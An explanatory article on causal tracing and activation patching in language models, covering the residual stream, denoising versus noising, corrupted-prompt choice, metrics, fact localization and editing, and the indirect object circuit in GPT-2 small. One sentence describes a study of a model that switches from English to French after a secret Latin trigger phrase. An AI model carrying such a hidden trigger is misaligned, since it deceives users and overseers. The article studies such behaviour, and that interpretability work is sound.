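# Causal tracing in language models and the limits of explaining one token at a time

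## How a language model computes its next token

Causal tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produced a particular output. Researchers overwrite something inside the network while it runs, or split its activity into separate contributions, and measure the effects. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what AI models do by studying their internal computation. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every fragment that could come next. Almost all of these models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017.

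Anyone with a copy of a transformer can inspect and change every intermediate number it computes. There are a great many of these numbers, though, and few have an obvious meaning. Every causal tracing result is about some of them, so it helps to know what they are.

### From a prompt to a score for every token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on language models. In one example, it runs the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, and the model continues with "Rome".

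A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um", and other models split it differently. Each token has an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) stored in a table that the model learned in training. Older models such as GPT-2 add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while newer ones usually incorporate position during attention.

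From then on there is one running vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give a formula for this step. In simpler notation, it is

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the vector at one position before and after the layer, $a$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m$ is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. The running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, and the same word covers the outputs of smaller parts, such as $a$ and $m$. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each layer reads the vector.

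Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds much of its analysis on this fact. The stream is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write in different directions without disturbing each other. What one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, one can also ask how much each term contributed to the final result.

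Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains a number of heads that run in parallel. A head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

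Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

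Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it attends to (the QK circuit), and its values and output matrix determine what it copies from them (the OV circuit). At the final word "of", for instance, one head might put most of its weight on "um", the last token of the building's name, and copy information about the building's location. If the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so the copying is much easier to analyse than how the weights are computed.

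The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector up into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and multiplies back down:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries in the larger space are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information and retrieving facts.

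After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because it exponentiates them, the difference between two logits sets the ratio of their probabilities. If "Rome" had a logit of 18 and "Paris" one of 15 (invented numbers), "Rome" would be $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable, whatever the other scores were. The program running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

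The model applies the unembedding at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "um". Only the prediction at the last position is used to extend the text. This is less obvious than it sounds. When Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, an unplanned discussion of the point took up much of the session.

### Writing more than one token

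One pass through the model yields one new token. To get another, the program appends the first to the input and runs the model again, now on "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome". Each such pass is a generation step. For a prompt $X$ and a reply $Y$ of $T$ tokens, *PrefillShare* (2026) gives the standard formula

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

in which $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply so far. Every token conditions all the later ones. If a random draw had produced "ancient" in place of "Rome", the next step would have started from a different text.

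Because of the causal mask, the model doesn't need to reprocess the whole text at each step. Later tokens cannot affect the activations at earlier positions, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, so the program can store the keys and values from those positions and reuse them. Generation then has two phases. In the first, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the key-value cache. In the second, according to *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026), each step computes one new query, key and value per layer, compares the query with all the stored keys, and appends the new key and value to the cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) puts the cache's size at roughly 320 KiB per token for one common design with 70 billion parameters, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of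 128K tokens.

One step can therefore influence later steps in two ways, through the token it adds to the text and through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. In an undisturbed run, the text fully determines the cache, since a fresh pass over the same tokens would produce the same keys and values. This is no longer true once a researcher overwrites an activation. The layers above that activation compute altered keys and values, which stay in the cache, and later steps use them even if the model chooses the same token as it would have without the change.

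### A graph whose nodes can be overwritten

A language model's activations can be arranged in a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Drawing an arrow from each activation to those computed from it gives a computational graph. The graph has no loops within a single pass, because information moves only to later layers and never to earlier tokens. Every path runs from the input to the next-token prediction.

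Meng and colleagues treat this grid as a causal graph in the statistician's sense, and the comparison holds up unusually well. A medical researcher can never observe what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), neural networks avoid this problem because one can run the same input twice, once unchanged and once with a single node set to another value, and compare the outputs. Only values downstream of that node can change.

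A node in the graph can be a whole layer's output at one position, a single head, or a single neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so saying that "neuron 2,071 caused the answer" may explain very little. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, called features, which are learned, are each active on few inputs, and often correspond to a concept people can name. One common way to get them is to train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found this way may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept.

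### Why reading an activation is not enough

In an older approach, researchers read a model's activations without changing them. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand, which takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. Its three middle units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the unit that holds $i+j+k$ and does not use the other two. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe for $i+j$ would score perfectly on the unit that holds it, and one might mistakenly conclude that the network adds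 the first two numbers and then the third.

An intervention shows that the network does not use the $i+j$ unit as an intermediate sum. On the input (4, 5, 6), the unit holds 9. If the network used the unit this way, copying that 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) would change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention and use it to test a whole proposed algorithm. For every pair of inputs, swapping an activation should change the network's output exactly as swapping the matching variable changes the algorithm's output.

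Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at individual objects' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying an object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. An intervention can therefore reveal an influence that a probe would miss, although it does not by itself show what information the activation carries.

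The evidence for language models is a little less clear. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations read by a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they align with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the sensitivity ranking already estimates the effect of removal. The gap also narrowed, to 12 percent against 8.5 percent, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them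 on the other. The probe-only features therefore do affect the answer somewhat, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter for it.

The same kind of test works on the Colosseum prompt. Lincroft and colleagues ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and saved the layer-20 activation at "Tower". When they converted it directly into token scores, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, which shows what the activation contains. They then ran the Colosseum prompt with this activation in place of the layer-20 activation at "um", and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation was therefore enough to change the answer in this context. The result does not show that the model holds the information nowhere else, or that layer 20 would matter for another pair of prompts.

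### Where the methods came from

Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This branch of statistics measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their analogy, a drug causes headaches, and patients respond by taking aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug corresponds to a change in the prompt, and the aspirin to a neuron or an attention head. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes with "man". Much of the effect passed through relatively few components.

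In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) swapped activations between inputs to test whether a model followed a particular algorithm for handling negation. The 2021 work on causal abstraction developed this into a general method. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, which disrupts the model's answer, and then restored single activations to see which could recover it. Their results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

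In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) list activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as names for one standard tool. "Activation patching" is now the usual term for copying a saved activation from one run into another. "Causal tracing" can also mean the whole family of methods, so calling the 2022 technique "noise-based causal tracing" helps avoid confusion.

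All these experiments measure the model's answer at a single position, where it chooses between words such as he and she, True and False, or Rome and Paris. More elaborate methods look for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues observe that most of these methods also explain how the model produced one specific token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many generated tokens remains hard to analyse. An assistant's reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model generates each one in a separate step, from a slightly longer text. This raises the question of what a causal account of one token can establish about how the model writes a whole reply.

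## Activation patching and what its two directions test

The swap that changed the answer to the Colosseum prompt from "Rome" to "Paris" was a single patch, at one layer and one position. Researchers who don't yet know where to look make hundreds or thousands of patches, one for every place in the model, and compare the effects.

### The procedure

Suppose the aim is to find where a model works out that the Colosseum is in Rome. The usual steps, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe, are these:

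1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the respect under study, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.
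5. See how far the logits have moved towards those of the clean run.
6. Repeat for every layer and position, or for every head or MLP.

Patching each token position at each layer takes 480 runs for a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model, and that covers the residual stream alone. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged input, leaves out every pair whose prompts differ in length.

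A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, then

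$$R = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

and the patch has recovered three quarters of the gap. In terms of probability, "Rome" was about 20 times as likely as "Paris" in the clean run, about a third as likely in the corrupted run, and about 7 times as likely after the patch.

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. They don't add up to 1 across the model because patches overlap. The residual stream at layer 20 contains most of what was in it at layer 19, so both layers might score 0.75. The fraction becomes erratic when the gap in the denominator is small. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, therefore keeps only pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5.

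### Denoising and noising

The steps above describe denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour, which shows whether the clean activation is needed. The two methods often give different lists of important components, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why.

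Suppose first that a model has three components, A, B and C, where C = A AND B and only C directly affects the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising A gives 1 AND 0, which is 0, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of B, and only denoising C restores the output. Noising A gives 0 AND 1, which is also 0, so the behaviour breaks, as it does when B or C is noised. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C.

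With an OR gate, the results are reversed. Denoising A gives 1 OR 0, which is 1, so restoring either input is enough and denoising finds all three. Noising A gives 0 OR 1, which is still 1, so the output survives, and only noising C breaks it. (The paper has "denoising" at this last point, where the gate requires noising.)

Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like an AND gate, while two heads that can each perform the same function, possibly with one only as a backup, behave like an OR gate. A researcher who tries only noising and sees no effect may therefore dismiss a component that is sufficient by itself.

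Heimersheim and Nanda also invented a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron that responds to the mixture of the two embeddings raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters, and the corrupted prompts are random pairs of words.

Noising shows that both embeddings, the head and the neuron are necessary, while denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head's output puts "Nobel" next to a random word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" puts "Peace" next to a copy of another random word, so the neuron never receives "Nobel" and "Peace" together. Restoring the neuron itself works only because its saved value already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so the result doesn't mean that the neuron completes the phrase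 alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the components that denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit, like all the wires exposed by cutting a cable at one point.

The results change again with different corrupted prompts, although the head's role in completing the phrase stays the same. If only the first word is random ("X Peace"), only "Nobel" is missing, and restoring the head's output is sufficient. If only the second word is random ("Nobel Y"), the head copies the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect in either direction. Researchers who need to know which connection carries a signal use path patching, a finer method that limits a patch to one route through the model.

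### How the corrupted prompt determines what a patch can find

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several comparisons. Comparing it with the same phrase in Italian would locate where the model represents the language of the text, and comparing it with "The Louvre is in" would locate where the model handles the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the part that determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

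Activation patching misses components that do the same thing in both runs, however important they are. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. Benchmarks for these methods have to choose the corrupted prompts in advance. The benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) pairs every input with a fixed counterpart so that all entrants look for the same thing.

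Zhang and Nanda measured how much the results depend on the choice of corruption. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task that includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three heads. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the experiment found all three. They recommend trying several corruptions because any single one may miss some components.

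### Zeros, averages, noise and matched prompts

Some methods don't need a second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Both methods are less specific than patching. An activation in the Colosseum prompt may help represent that the text is English, that it is a statement about a place, and which landmark it concerns. Removing the activation damages the output if the output depends on any of these.

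Noise-based causal tracing corrupts the embeddings of the key tokens. It works for any prompt because it doesn't require a matching one. However, the model never processed corrupted embeddings in training, so it may malfunction in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts, in which one real name or landmark replaces another. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject (the landmark or person that the fact is about). With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16. With matched prompts, the peak was hard to see, and across different settings the peak with noise was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, though, matched prompts gave the more concentrated effects.

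The name movers' attention may explain the difference. On ordinary sentences, they give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with another name changes the correct answer, and they attend to the new one. After noise is added, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the heads as well as removing information. They recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist.

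Matched prompts only partly solve the problem. Both original runs are natural, but the patched run combines an activation from one with activations from the other, and that combination might never occur on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often produce activations outside the model's natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that the estimated effect of a patch includes interactions with the rest of the model, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Both findings are reasons to use prompt pairs that differ as little as possible.

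### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It is unaffected by any component that raises the logits of both answers equally, such as a head that makes names in general more likely. It also fits the way a transformer works, because each component adds to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the sum.

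The logit difference can mislead, though, because it may rise only because the wrong answer has become less likely. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model so badly that "Rome" and "Paris" had equal logits would move the difference from −1 to 0. The formula would then give a recovery of 0.25, although the model had recovered nothing. Such cases can be detected by checking the two logits separately.

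Probability is easier to understand, but the same contribution can look trivial in one run and decisive in another. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't go below zero, which hides components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the John-and-Mary circuit. With a matched prompt, the corrupted run gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so patching can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One of the two heads scored −0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005 and neither head showed up, though both were still visible in the logit difference.

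KL divergence compares whole probability distributions instead of two chosen words:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when $P$ equals the clean distribution. The effect of a patch is how much it reduces the KL divergence. This metric is useful when there is no obvious pair of answers to compare, but it counts any departure from the clean output, helpful or harmful, including changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

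### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In the best-known use of these methods, Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They took 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For each prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and they repeated this ten times with different noise. The noise was three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. They then restored the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time.

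Two regions stood out. One, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was to be expected, because the model reads its answer from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to answer. Restoring layer 15 there raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (The paper's appendix gives a figure that implies about 6.5 points.)

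Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately to find out which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more, recovering about 8 points around layer 32. In another test, they restored the residual stream at the last subject token but kept the later MLPs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later one still worked, as expected if the MLPs in between supply the information. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

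These are averages, and individual prompts vary. With the best layer chosen for each prompt, restoring a single activation at the last subject token brings the probability to 19.5 percent on average, higher than with any fixed layer. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive activations are at "Windows", not the last token.

The size of the effects also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak at layer 15 when they restored MLP layers one at a time. Restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects, so the layers seem to work jointly and the result can't be credited to any one of them. The choice of metric also mattered. With matched prompts, the MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

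The overall pattern has nevertheless held up in later models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the noise experiment on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several passes. All four showed the same early region, at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, and the MLPs accounted for most of its effect. The effects were much weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model were equally confident about, so these models seem to spread recall over more of the network.

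The exact layer is much less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 XL's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and a third wording to layer 20. They tried only a handful of facts, but the layer varied similarly in their other examples.

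### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues then used a method called ROME to change facts in the model. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. They chose a layer in the region they had identified by tracing, and the edits worked, which they took as further evidence that the middle MLPs store facts.

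In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where tracing finds that particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer and made edits at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the greatest possible increase.

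The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

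Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained less of the variation in edit success, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and edit success was clearest when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment.

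The results refute the idea that tracing one fact shows which layer to edit. They also undermine using edits to check tracing, because if an edit works at nearly any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute.

The findings of Hase and colleagues do not refute the tracing results. Restoring the activation does bring back the answer, and they accept that such experiments helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token. In their view, tracing is about where the model carries the information during a run, while editing is about where changing the weights can alter the answer. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and from two older models. Park and Jo later found mixed results in two diffusion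 models. Averaged over facts, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit in one model (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the relationship was much weaker in the other (0.33).

### Controls in recent experiments

A large recovery score can have uninteresting causes, so recent studies add patches that should fail. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies models that take speech as input, repeats its main patch at the first layer. The patch has almost no effect there, which shows that swapping activations doesn't change the answer at every layer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a secret Latin phrase of nine tokens. When they shuffled those nine tokens, the effects of all 128 heads they tested fell to nearly zero.

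Wessel (2026) uses two controls side by side in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. The task is to continue a pattern of arbitrary words. In the ABA pattern the third word repeats the first ("lamp river lamp"), and in ABB it repeats the second. With ten examples in the prompt, the open model Gemma 2-2B is right 99 percent of the time, but with one example it is right only about 17 percent of the time on ABA.

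Yang and colleagues had already found three groups of attention heads for this task. The first represents each word by its role in the pattern, the second continues the pattern, and the third retrieves the actual word. Wessel saved the outputs of these heads from ten-example prompts and patched them into one-example prompts. This is denoising, but with a prompt that has too few examples instead of a corrupted prompt.

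One control patches the same heads but takes their outputs from a donor prompt with the same pattern and entirely different words. Any effect that remains can't come from the donor's words. The other control keeps the original donor but patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The table gives percent accuracy on ABA prompts with one example.

| What Wessel patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
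|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Pattern-continuing heads | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| The same heads, donor with different words | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| All three groups | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Random heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the pattern-continuing heads work equally well with a donor that shares no words with the prompt, so they seem to carry the pattern itself. In Gemma and Qwen, 50 to 70 percent of the gain remains with such a donor, and the rest must depend on the particular words. Patching random heads made Gemma worse but raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points, so a small gain may mean nothing.

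The top score is harder to interpret because the original donor has the same answer as the prompt it is patched into, so the retrieval heads might just be delivering that word. Wessel argues against this explanation by noting that patching the retrieval heads alone gave Gemma only 67 percent. A donor with different words would have been a stronger test, but Wessel reports that control only for the pattern-continuing heads.

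Better evidence comes from prompts that contain only the first two words of a pattern, with no examples. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised its ABA accuracy on these prompts from 1 to 56 percent. Given the same prompt, Gemma produced the first word when the patched activations came from an ABA prompt and the second when they came from an ABB prompt, although both source prompts ended with the same two words.

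Wessel also tested whether the retrieval heads are needed. Adding a single vector, averaged from correct ten-example runs, to the residual stream raised ABA accuracy on these prompts to 86 percent. Zeroing the nine retrieval heads lowered it to 13 percent. Zeroing heads can cause general damage, but zeroing the seven pattern-continuing heads instead left accuracy at 65 percent, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

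## Finding paths and circuits

Wessel could patch three groups of heads because other researchers had already worked out how the groups fit together. Ordinary activation patching doesn't reveal these connections, because overwriting a head's output can affect every later component that reads the residual stream, and the measured effect combines all of those changes.

In a small invented network, head A writes a number $a$, and a later head B reads it and writes $b = 2a$. The output is $a + b$. In the clean run $a$ is 1, so the output is 3. In the corrupted run $a$ is 0, and patching that value into the clean run lowers the output to 0. To find how much of this drop bypasses B, one can set $a$ to 0 while holding $b$ at its clean value of 2. The output is then 2, so A's direct effect is a drop of 1. If only B reads the corrupted value, the output is 1 + 0 = 1, so the effect mediated by B is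 a drop of 2. In Vig and colleagues' analogy, the direct effect is what the drug itself does to the patient's health, and the mediated effect is what it does through the aspirin. The two effects add up to the total drop here because the network is linear, but in a transformer they generally don't.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these effects. The method tests one connection, from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver. The receiver can be the logits, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. It works as follows:

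1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other attention head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
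4. Compare the logit difference with that of the undisturbed run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. The method is a form of noising, so it also misses backups. The 2023 paper *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* generalized the technique into a formalism for stating and testing claims about where in a model a behaviour arises.

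### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated and no answer stood out.

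A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that the model does something similar, with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They sorted these heads into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do | Path that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name to the output | To the logits |
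| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
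| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled | To the logits, with the name movers disabled |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first testing the path from each head at the last position to the logits. Corrupting this path for three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, while corrupting it for two others raised it. To check that the first three heads copy names, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into token scores. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

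Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything has been repeated, so its key is unlikely to contain much information about the task. They therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four. Corrupting the paths from all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They named these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

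The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that preserved one and changed the other. With new names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original name signal but the positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". With both signals reversed, it fell to −3.16. Position therefore matters more than the name, and the sum of the two effects fits the measurements with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference.

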